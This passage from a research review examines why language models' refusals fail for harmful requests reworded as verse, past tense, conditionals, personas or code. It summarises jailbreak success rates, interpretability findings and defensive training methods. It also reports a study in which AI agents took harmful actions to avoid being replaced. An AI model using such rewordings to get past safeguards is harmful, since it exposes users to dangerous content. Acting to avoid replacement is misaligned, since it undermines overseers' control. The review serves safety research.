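In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to do things the model cannot do, and to answer questions with missing details. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. But steering along any of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests in the test and 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Directions from safety refusals produced warnings about harm or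 illegality, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues attribute these results to a core of internal features that all the refusals share, along with others specific to a style or subject.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overlap between refusing because a request is unsafe and refusing because the model does not know the answer. In tests using 213 sets of closely matched requests, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. They differed markedly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

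Because of this overlap, a model might refuse an obscure poem only because it cannot identify the request. Its refusal signal could still look much like that of a model that had recognized a danger. A strong refusal signal therefore does not prove that the model understood the harm, so researchers need to measure harmfulness separately.

Models also differ in what makes them refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with patching, which means copying part of the activations from one request into a closely matched one and observing what changes. In OLMo-3-7B, with 42 matched pairs, copying more of the model's representation of right and wrong raised the share of the full effect on moral judgments from 46% with three directions to 66% with 16. The share for refusal stayed at about a quarter, roughly what the harmfulness direction achieved alone. Refusal depended on moral content more broadly in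 Llama-3.1-8B, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. A poem that weakened one narrow harm signal might therefore affect refusal more in OLMo than in Llama.

Yang, Meier and colleagues found in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) that when models reason before answering, the written reasoning can also reinforce or undo a refusal. Measurements taken at the end of the prompt may therefore miss part of how these models decide whether to refuse.

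### How three kinds of rewording affect the two signals

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to both signals when a reworded request gets a harmful answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and computed the two directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts at the same token positions as Zhao and colleagues. They then measured successful jailbreaks from three non-literary families: persona framing, which gives the model a character to play; semantic rewriting, which paraphrases the request; and code obfuscation, which presents it as programming.

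They also tracked the signals as the model answered, using new directions computed from the first 32 tokens of replies. The table shows the pattern in Llama.

| Type of prompt | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words | High | High | High |
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Lower than for harmless requests | High | High |
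| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

Harm recognition often returned while the model was writing its answer. With persona framing and semantic rewriting, the harm and refusal signals were both strong during the answer, even where one had been missing at the prompt. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal came too late, after the prompt had already steered the model toward answering.

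Chua and colleagues list among their contributions the finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but semantically rewritten prompts activated it and still got harmful answers. Perhaps the refusal signal has little effect when the harmfulness signal is missing. Or the refusal direction, which came from plainly worded prompts, may partly reflect a cautious or educational tone. Chua and colleagues note that the paraphrases resembled educational material, which could explain why the harmfulness signal was lower for them than for harmless requests.

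The pattern also varies by layer and model. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and separate only in later layers, so a study of layer 12 alone might mistake the two signals for one. The table describes layer 27. The contrasts were weaker in Qwen because persona framing and semantic rewriting both left moderate to high readings on both signals. In three more model families, the separation varied at the prompt but was more consistent during the answer.

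### Training a model to connect harm with refusal

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is also the name of a training method that Chua and colleagues developed from these findings. For each harmful prompt, training reduces this quantity:

$$\max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

The two values of p are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and m is a target of 0.5. If a harmful prompt has a harmfulness value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal value. For harmless prompts, training lowers either value if it is positive. The same rule applies during the answer. Other terms train the model to refuse and to keep its replies to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

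The formula scores each signal separately, so it does not directly reward a connection between them. But it raises both on the same prompts, and after training the two directions were better aligned in the targeted layers. Chua and colleagues hoped that either signal would then be enough to produce a refusal.

They compared HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same examples. The jailbreak test covered persuasion, semantic rewriting, story framing and code obfuscation. The last row of the table gives the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look alarming.

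| Result (%) | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average ASR | 43.0 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| ASR, story framing | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| ASR, code obfuscation | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Over-refusal | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |

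HARC cut the average ASR about 4.7-fold in both models. Ordinary training on the same examples cut it about 2.5-fold or more, so much of the improvement did not require coupling. The two methods differed more in over-refusal, which rose sharply with ordinary training and fell with HARC. Coupling may not explain all of that difference, because the ordinary training lacked the term that protects replies to harmless prompts.

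Defense against code obfuscation improved least. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the weak harm signals that obfuscated code already produced, since HARC strengthens a model's existing recognition of harm and cannot create it. If they are right, HARC could also indirectly test whether models recognize harm in verse. It should help a great deal if they do, and much less if metaphor hides the harm as thoroughly as code does.

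Story framing is the closest the study comes to literature. The fall to 1% suggests that the model still represented the harm in those stories, either in the request or in the answer. But Chua and colleagues did not measure the internal signals for stories, and ordinary training had already reduced the rate to 9%.

### What the four explanations predict for verse

The four explanations fairly directly imply predictions about these two signals, though the researchers who proposed them did not state these predictions. They apply, for example, to a harmful request that a model refuses in prose but answers in verse.

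If metaphor makes harm less noticeable to the model, the harmfulness and refusal signals should both be weaker for the poem than for the prose version, because refusal normally depends on recognizing harm. The harmfulness signal may return during the answer, because the model can reply to a figurative poem in plain language.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to recognize harm mostly in pretraining, where they also learn to read verse. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 fairly small models, including base models, which have had no refusal training. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's moral representations formed during pretraining, whereas its refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor in the base model.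 If models do learn to recognize harm in pretraining, the explanation based on safety data predicts instead that a shortage of verse in that data would leave harm recognition intact but weaken its link to refusal.

The surface-cue explanation predicts the same readings. So does the cultural-license explanation, since a model has to represent something as transgressive before it can allow it as art.

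| Explanation | Harmfulness signal in verse | Refusal signal in verse | Intervention that should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little literary writing in safety data | Stays high | Falls | Train on refusals of other harmful poems |
| Refusal depends on surface cues | Stays high | Falls | Restore the missing cue, in the text or by steering, and keep the verse |
| Metaphor lowers harm salience | Falls | Falls | Raise the harmfulness signal to its level in prose |
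| Cultural license | Stays high | Falls | Weaken the model's representation of the text as art, without changing the text |

Telling apart the three explanations that share a pattern requires interventions, which change one suspected cause and leave the rest of the request alone.

Steering a model hard enough along the harmfulness direction makes it refuse even a cake recipe, so a refusal produced this way would be little evidence for the metaphor explanation. A fairer test would raise the harmful poem's signal only to the level of the prose version's, as in the hazelnut example, and apply the same change to a harmless poem. If the metaphor explanation is right, the model should refuse the harmful poem and answer the harmless one. But if the harmful poem already had the same signal as the prose, something else would have to explain why the model answered it.

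Retraining is harder to interpret. If a model refused more harmful poems after training on refusals of other poems, its safety data would clearly have been too narrow, but we wouldn't know how that gap had affected the way it read poems. The new examples might have stopped it from relying on surface cues, as more varied grammar did for Klerings and colleagues, or they might have taught it that putting a harmful request in verse doesn't make it acceptable.

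The harmfulness reading can be misleading. Researchers usually compute the direction from prose, so it may partly reflect the phrasing and trigger words that *False Sense of Security* warns about. A poem without those words would then get a lower reading even if the model still recognized the harm, and the effect of removing surface cues could be mistaken for an effect of metaphor. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports a related difficulty with a probe transferred to encoded prompts, where the result was withdrawn because the researchers could not establish that it measured what they intended. A useful check for verse would be to test whether the direction separates harmful poems from harmless ones of similar style and length.

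A harmfulness direction averaged over many kinds of harm may also give misleading measurements. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A rewritten request could therefore score lower on the averaged direction just because its topic shifted slightly. Researchers should compare each poem with its own prose version and, where they have enough examples, compute a separate direction for each hazard.

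## First explanation: safety training data contains little verse or drama

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization in 2023 to explain failures on encoded text and other unusual inputs, and Bisconti and colleagues later applied it to poetry. On this view, a model can become good at following instructions written in verse without learning to refuse harmful ones.

Instruction training teaches the model to do what a request asks, and the model also does this with kinds of text that the instruction examples left out. Refusal training carries over to fewer kinds of text, so Wei and colleagues think the model answers some unfamiliar requests without taking safety into account.

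A shortage of verse in the safety data can't explain the problem by itself. Requests in verse are presumably rare in the instruction examples too, yet models still follow them, so the tendency to answer must generalize better than the tendency to refuse. Wei and colleagues observe this difference but don't explain it. One possible reason is that pretraining text contains many questions followed by answers and few followed by refusals.

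### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues describe a conflict between following instructions and being safe, which they call competing objectives. This conflict can affect familiar requests too. Suppose a user asks the kitchen assistant for a hazelnut torte recipe in the form of a shopping list. The assistant was trained on many refusals of nut recipes, but a refusal would not follow the instruction about format.

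To test this idea, the researchers kept 32 harmful requests the same and changed only the instructions around them. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when the instructions conflicted with refusing, and to none when they were reversed. The reversed instructions looked just as odd, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the difference.

Wei and colleagues argue that more safety data would not remove this conflict, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. GPT-4, for example, was trained to give the answers that people preferred while staying close to its pretrained version. New data should do more to reduce mismatched generalization, provided it covers the right kinds of input.

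Bisconti and colleagues write that poems lead models to put helpfulness and literary interpretation ahead of safety. This explanation involves competing objectives, although a request in verse adds no second task. If they are right, adding more verse to safety training data might not fix the problem.

### What the explanation predicts

If this explanation is right, a literary form can weaken refusals only in a model that understands the form. Wei and colleagues found this pattern with a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo misunderstood 91% of the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to 3%, the same rate as for unencoded requests. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%.

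We can write the relationship roughly as

$$\text{ASR} \approx c \times (1 - g)$$

where c is the share of requests in a given form that the model understands, and g is the share of those that it refuses. A small model that understands 40% of harmful poems and refuses half of those would have an attack success rate of 20%. A larger model that understands 90% and also refuses half would have a rate of 45%, but if it refused 80% of the poems it understood, the rate would be only 18%. Larger models can therefore do better or worse than smaller ones. This fits the mixed results for model size, but it also means that those results are weak evidence unless researchers measure understanding separately.

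The explanation makes three other predictions:

- Among forms that a model understands equally well, those that are rarer in the safety data should have higher attack success rates.
- Adding refusals in a form should lower the rate for that form.
- The model should answer harmless verse normally, because it has had no reason to treat verse as a warning sign.

Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3, an early model, to refuse harmful role play. In their tests, it refused nearly all the role-play prompts, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other method of attack still worked. The added training seems to have made the model refuse role play, including some that was harmless, without protecting it more generally.

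### Why tests need harmless requests

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how much a test can miss if it includes only harmful requests. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, both in plain text and in an unusual character set. They then calculated what they call the harm gap:

$$\text{harm gap} = \text{refusal rate for harmful requests} - \text{refusal rate for harmless requests}$$

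| Model | Plain: harmful refused (%) | Plain: harmless refused (%) | Plain: gap (points) | Encoded: harmful refused (%) | Encoded: harmless refused (%) | Encoded: gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

Llama refused harmful encoded requests most often, but it refused harmless ones just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests but was much better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

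The same could be true of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a very low attack success rate on the benchmark poems. Testing harmless poems would also help to interpret a high rate. If a model refused fewer requests in verse, both harmful ones and harmless ones that look alarming, verse may have made it less cautious in general.

Harmless requests can also show whether the model understands the form. Mistral refused everything written in a second character set because it could not read the text. Wei and colleagues used one harmless control prompt to check whether models could follow the format, but they did not use it to measure over-refusal.

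The encoding study also followed one model through a complete published post-training process. The harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points for plain requests and from 20 to 46 for encoded ones. So safety training carried over to the unfamiliar format, but the difference between the two formats hardly changed. The refusal rate for harmful encoded requests would not have shown this improvement on its own, since it went from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

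### The past-tense study

The clearest early retraining experiment was about grammar rather than literature. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) put 100 harmful requests into the past tense and counted each request as a success if any of 20 attempts got a harmful answer. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, and was 57% with a single attempt. The models tested are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the retraining result is still useful.

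Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and paired each version with the same one-line refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples mixed with ordinary conversations, then tested it on the other 50 requests. They also measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Refusals in the training mix | ASR in the past tense (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
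|---|---:|---:|
| No additional training | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

The training carried over to requests the model had not seen, as the data explanation predicts. But among the training mixes that brought the ASR to zero, the one with the fewest refusal examples also raised over-refusal sevenfold. The researchers expected more data to improve this trade-off. They report no test on harmless past-tense questions, so the model may partly have learned to refuse past-tense questions about sensitive subjects.

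Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the original failure to a lack of past-tense examples in the refusal data, though they had no access to that data. Some of their other results suggest a second cause. Future-tense requests worked less well than past-tense ones, with a success rate of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for Claude in the past tense. They suggest that the safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as less dangerous.

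OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, provide some support for the second possibility. Summaries of their reasoning sometimes mentioned that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because the question was historical. Since the models did consider safety, this differs somewhat from the failure Wei and colleagues describe. It looks more like a learned exception for history, similar to the exception for art that the cultural-license explanation proposes.

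### What safety data sets contain

No one appears to have published a count of how much verse or drama safety data sets contain. Bisconti and colleagues state that poetry is abundant in pretraining data and underrepresented in safety data, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it for the models in the poetry study because most companies keep their data private.

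Researchers have examined open data sets for other purposes. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) classifies refusals in such data by the reason for refusing. *Refuse without Refusal* examines 256 examples from an open safety data set and finds that most of the refusals include a rationale. Both studies looked at the answers, but counting the requests by literary form in a similar way would be fairly easy.

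Safety tests are also narrow in form. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) words its basic set of harmful prompts as commands, partly because users often write that way. Klerings and colleagues note that the requests in JailbreakBench, which the past-tense and encoding studies also used, were all originally commands. These are tests, not training data, but a developer who relied on the original prompts would not notice that a model was weaker against requests in verse.

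The closest thing to an audit is *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025), which separated 2,134 harmful requests into a topic and a phrase asking for a certain kind of answer, such as a list. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the phrase was present. The researchers also found, surprisingly, that phrases that had weakened refusals were more common than phrases that had not in the public instruction data for OLMo, a family of open models.

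This seems to contradict the prediction that refusal training is weaker for rarer forms, but the researchers counted phrases in all the instruction data, not just in the refusals. A form may be risky when a model has seen many harmless requests in that form and few refusals. Suppose two forms each have 50 refusals, but one appears in 100 training examples and the other in 10,000. Half of the examples in the first form are refusals, compared with 0.5% in the second, so the model is much more likely to associate the second form with answering.

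Requests for poems probably resemble the second case, because "write me a poem about autumn" is a common, harmless request. But requests that are themselves written as poems may be rare among both the refusals and the ordinary examples. An audit would therefore need to count these two kinds of request separately, and divide each count into refusals and harmless requests.

### Adding refusals in a literary style

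Xiao and colleagues also tested whether safety examples in a matching style help models keep refusing. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless requests for poems, which made all three more likely to answer harmful requests for poems. They then repeated the training twice, once with ordinary safety examples added and once with 50 safety examples that also asked for poems. The table gives the change in ASR from the original model, in percentage points.

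| Model | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Safety examples asking for poems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Ordinary safety examples prevented some of the damage, but only the matching ones prevented all of it. This is good evidence that the style of refusal examples matters and that a small number can be enough. However, the researchers had created the weakness by training on so many harmless poem requests, and the prompts were prose instructions to write a poem. No published experiment seems to have added refusals of requests in verse to the training data and then tested the model on other poems.

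Models may also have learned something from the matching examples that applies to other styles, since Xiao and colleagues report that their method kept models safe on styles absent from the training data. If that holds for requests in verse, developers might not need separate examples of sonnets, ballads and plays.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which trains models to draft an answer and then check it for safety, also found that models resisted jailbreaks better when their training data included more kinds of them. But the more varied data set was larger, and some of the added kinds appeared in the study's tests. The improvement may therefore come from the extra data or from practice on the tested kinds of attack, rather than from variety.

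*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes a different approach, training the model to respond the same way to a direct harmful request and a reworded version of it. The model's own refusal of the direct request serves as the example, so nobody has to write a new refusal for each form. The researchers trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on another 100, but the rewording had the same format in both sets. Training on pairs of prose and verse would show whether this approach works for poetry. Researchers could also use harmless pairs to check that the model still answers harmless requests in verse, such as one for a cake recipe.

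### How far is a poem from the safety data?

Even if safety data contains too little verse, we still don't know what the model learned from the examples it was trained on. It may have learned to refuse requests that contain certain words, requests phrased as commands, or harmful requests in prose generally, and any of these patterns of refusal could fail on a poem.

The explanation is also hard to disprove unless researchers measure how far each form is from the safety data. Otherwise they can call a form distant when it has a high attack success rate and close when it has a low one. Galisai and colleagues found that theological debate weakened refusals much more than stream of consciousness did, but they did not measure how common either style was in any model's safety data. Both are probably very rare there, so the difference is weak evidence for or against this explanation.

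Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training carried over between languages, but in their own tests it often did not carry over to the past tense. This is surprising because a request in the past tense looks closer to an English safety example than the same request in another language does. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but represent different tenses differently. If so, the distance that matters is between the model's internal representations, and it may not match how different two texts look to us.

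A format's distance from the safety training data also doesn't predict whether a model will refuse too little or too much. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Mistral refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text but 91% in the first character set. Tülu-3-8B refused 93% in the first character set but only 44% in the second, although it could read both.

A better test would control the training data from the start. Developers could train several copies of the kitchen assistant to refuse the same number of requests for nut recipes, with 0, 10 or 100 of those requests in verse, and keep the number of harmless rhymed requests the same. If the explanation is right, copies trained on more refused requests in verse should refuse more rhymed requests for nut recipes, while still answering rhymed requests for nut-free ones. Training on limericks and testing on sonnets would show how well the training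 carries over to another verse form.

### Training on examples or on principles

Adding literary forms to safety training data one at a time will not be enough if models learn to refuse in each form separately. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found that training a model to refuse harmful requests in some discourse types did not reliably protect it in others. Bisconti and colleagues argue that literary and cultural forms are too numerous for developers to list them all.

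In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on synthetic documents that discussed how the model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on examples of that behavior. They reasoned that a model could often draw several lessons from the same examples if it saw only the examples.

They first showed this with preferences about cheese. They trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences, one based on affordability and the other on support for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy came to favor cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Similarly, training on refusals of prose requests could teach a model to decline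 harmful requests in general or only those in prose, and the reasons it has learned might determine which.

Li and colleagues also tested AI agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Training on documents that teach principles, and then on examples, cut the rate of bad behavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on examples with written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more of this example data, however, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero, so a large enough set of examples can sometimes replace the documents.

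They also compared explaining the reasons for rules with adding more detailed rules. Both helped, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its rules this way 20% of the time with basic rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. Adding refusals for each new literary form is a little like adding detailed rules, so these results give some reason to try explanations for verse too.

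OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. Training on documents meant to make a model more or less aligned had effects in situations close to those in the documents, but the effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference. OpenAI used documents from a different study, so its results do not directly contradict Li and colleagues' results, but they show that this kind of training does not always generalize.

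Neither team tested requests in verse. Researchers could do so by training two models on the same prose refusals, after teaching only one of them the reasons for refusing. If that model refused harmful poems more often than the other and still answered harmless ones, the lack of verse in safety data would matter less than whether a model had learned why it should refuse.

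## Second explanation: refusals depend on surface wording and grammar

Many of the harmful requests in refusal training contain alarming words, and many are commands. A model may have come to rely on these surface cues because they are easier to learn to recognize than harm itself.

If this explanation is right, restoring a missing cue to a request should restore the refusal, even though the meaning stays the same. The model should also refuse harmless requests more often when they contain such a cue. Researchers have tested both predictions on prose, mostly by changing grammar or vocabulary, so their results are only indirect evidence about verse.

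### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

Language models can learn shortcuts of this kind. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained open OLMo-2 models on artificial data in which facts about each subject, such as countries or artistic genres, always had their own sentence pattern. They chose neutral wording that gave no hint of the subject.

After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 51% in a pattern borrowed from another subject. It still got 90% right when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites and kept the usual pattern. The model had come to rely more on the arrangement of nouns and verbs than on the meaning of the sentence. The largest model did no better, falling from 94% to 40% when the pattern changed.

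Shaib and colleagues also found that some sentence patterns made OLMo-2-7B refuse less often, while others made it refuse more often. However, their main experiment used artificial data that tied each subject to a sentence pattern much more tightly than ordinary training data does, so it shows only that models can learn to rely on such a link.

### Grammar and refusal in 16 models

Klerings and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this explanation. They tried to change only the grammar of requests, starting with 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones that look alarming. A language model rewrote each command in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional, a noun phrase, a passive question, and questions in the present, past and future. For a cake recipe, the passive question might be "How is a sponge cake baked?" and the noun phrase "Instructions for the baking of a sponge cake."

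They tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the ten-attempt count. The conditional had the highest ASR of the seven forms in every model, exceeding commands by between 15 percentage points (Tülu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B). Chance is an unlikely explanation because the same form was worst in all 16 models, although picking the worst form afterwards can exaggerate an effect. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families, the gap between conditionals and commands was wider in the larger model.

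The judge model probably did not inflate these figures. Its labels differed from the human labels on 10 of 120 answers, and in 9 of those 10 it marked a refusal where the human marked compliance.

The past-tense study had turned commands into questions as well as changing their tense. In their experiment, Klerings and colleagues also found that each change had its own effect. They separately studied a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, trying each prompt once without random sampling. It gave harmful answers to none of the 100 commands, 11 of the present-tense questions and 17 of the past-tense ones.

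One objection is that grammar is part of meaning. A command asks for help, whereas a hypothetical question may express curiosity, and a person might reasonably treat the two differently. Some of the effect could come from the model inferring the user's purpose, perhaps wrongly, rather than reacting to a meaningless cue. Gemma-2 2B answered only 2 of the 100 harmful requests when they were phrased as statements, so it did not simply answer anything that wasn't a command.

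### Does the model still detect the harm?

If grammar affects refusal but not the recognition of harm, a harm probe should work equally well in every form. Klerings and colleagues trained a probe on 70% of the commands, both harmful and harmless, and tested it on the remaining requests in all eight forms. Its accuracy stayed around 70% in every form, while the attack success rate varied widely. They conclude that the models recognize harm regardless of grammar, and that the failed refusals must have another cause.

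This is evidence against the idea that unusual grammar hides the harm, but the probe's 70% accuracy is modest when guessing would give 50%. The models' refusals separated the two kinds of command more accurately. Gemma-2 9B, for instance, refused 90% of the harmful commands and 10% of the alarming but harmless ones, equivalent to 90% accuracy. The probe therefore missed much of the information that the model was using, and that information could have weakened when the commands took other forms without changing the probe's score.

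The probe also averaged activations over every layer and every token. Zhao and colleagues had found that harmfulness and refusal are clearest at different tokens near the end of the prompt, so averaging could blur the two signals. Measuring how strong the harmfulness signal is at the last token of each request would be a more sensitive test.

### Strengthening the signal for a command

Klerings and colleagues then tested whether restoring the cue restores refusal. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. They searched the early layers of Gemma-2 2B for features that were more active in commands than in conditionals and that would raise the refusal signal if amplified.

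One feature in the fifth layer was labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands." The model had given harmful answers to 97 requests across the seven other forms. When the researchers strengthened this feature without changing the text, the model refused all 97. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount produced refusals in 18% of cases.

The surface-cue explanation predicts this result, but the comparison favors the chosen feature. The researchers selected that feature because it would raise the refusal signal and tuned its strength for the same purpose, while the random features did not have to meet any such condition. A stricter control would use features that raise the refusal signal equally well but are unrelated to grammar.

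It is also uncertain whether the feature represents only grammar. Another language model wrote the labels, and Klerings and colleagues treat them as rough guides. Seven of the nine features they tested restored more than 90% of refusals, and some of these had labels about phrases beginning with "how to", which appear in questions as well as commands. The best features reported for two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had labels about instructions or guidance, and restored 97% and 98% of refusals. Perhaps refusal depends on whether the model detects that someone wants instructions, which would be closer to the meaning of the request than the mood of a verb is.

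When the researchers strengthened the command feature, Gemma-2 2B refused 55% of the alarming but harmless requests it had previously answered, compared with all of the harmful ones. They report no random-feature result for the harmless requests, so part of the 55% may be a general effect of disturbing the model. In a separate test without steering, three models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands, so a command alone evidently does not make a model refuse.

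Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate" that depends on harm and a command form together. The command form makes refusal more likely, but a strong enough signal of harm can produce a refusal without it, so they go too far when they call syntax a necessary condition. Gemma-2 2B refused 98 of 100 harmful statements and 76 of 100 harmful conditionals, none of which were commands. Weakening the command feature in harmful commands ended only 23% of refusals and led to a harmful answer in 8% of cases.

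### Where the cue might come from

To see whether models could have learned this from their training data, Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training data for three open model families: Olmo-3, Apertus and Tülu-3. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the model family and the stage of training. The active voice was used in 96% to 97% of the prompts.

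The lopsided data does not explain why commands should prompt refusals, because most of it consists of ordinary requests with helpful answers. For Olmo-3 and Tülu-3, Klerings and colleagues found that the safety portion had a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest.

Suppose a data set has 100 refusals, half to commands and half to questions, and 900 ordinary answers, 85% of them to commands. About 6% of the commands (50 of 815) would then get a refusal, compared with 27% of the questions (50 of 185). A model that learned from these proportions would refuse questions more readily than commands, which is the opposite of what the researchers found.

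Other evidence suggests that command phrases can make a model more likely to answer. Xiao and colleagues found that most models gave more harmful answers when a phrase such as "create a list of" accompanied the harmful topic. A topic alone contains no specific request, which may account for some of the difference. But the effect was somewhat larger in models that gave more attention to the phrase than to the topic, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

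The retraining experiment is better evidence about cause. Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a sample of Tülu-3's data. The first copy's data had no refusals, the second's had refusals only of commands, and the third's had refusals of requests in many grammatical forms. Refusals made up about 1% of the data for the last two. The table gives the ASR over ten attempts.

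| Form of the harmful request | No refusals in training (%) | Refusals of commands only (%) | Refusals in varied forms (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Question, present | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

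Training the model to refuse harmful commands protected it completely against such commands but hardly at all against harmful requests phrased as conditionals. Training it on refusals of requests with more varied grammar protected it against conditionals too, without noticeably affecting its scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. This is strong evidence that the grammar of refusal examples can determine which harmful requests a model refuses.

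Retraining also raised the ASR for commands from 0% to 23%. The paper's introduction gives the worst-case improvement as 85% to 8%, but the highest rate after retraining was the 23% for commands. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this version of the training data contained fewer refusals of commands, while its many ordinary commands still taught the model to comply. They think a larger data set might reduce the problem. The higher rate for commands could matter in practice because people often phrase requests this way.

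The first column suggests that refusal training is not the whole cause. Even the copy trained without any refusal examples gave harmful answers to only 38% of commands, compared with 90% of conditionals. Chatbot conversations in the pretraining text may have taught the base model to refuse some requests, or the model may simply have written less useful replies to commands.

The experiment used the same eight forms for training and testing, so it can't show whether training on varied grammar would help with a form left out of that training. Klerings and colleagues also don't report how often the retrained models refused harmless requests. For poetry, the most useful follow-up would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests written in varied prose, then test it on both harmful and harmless requests in verse.

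### Alarming words

The evidence about vocabulary is more mixed. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested the effect of alarming words separately from that of harm. It sorted existing requests into four groups of 120, according to whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words from a list fixed in advance. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming words, compared with 8% of those without them.

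The result for harmful requests seems to contradict the surface-cue explanation. A model that refused only because of alarming words should have answered many of the harmful requests that lacked them. A harm probe also gave almost identical average scores, 0.983 and 0.982, to the harmful requests with and without alarming words. Its average score for harmless requests with alarming words was only 0.225, so the model often refused these requests even though the probe detected little harm.

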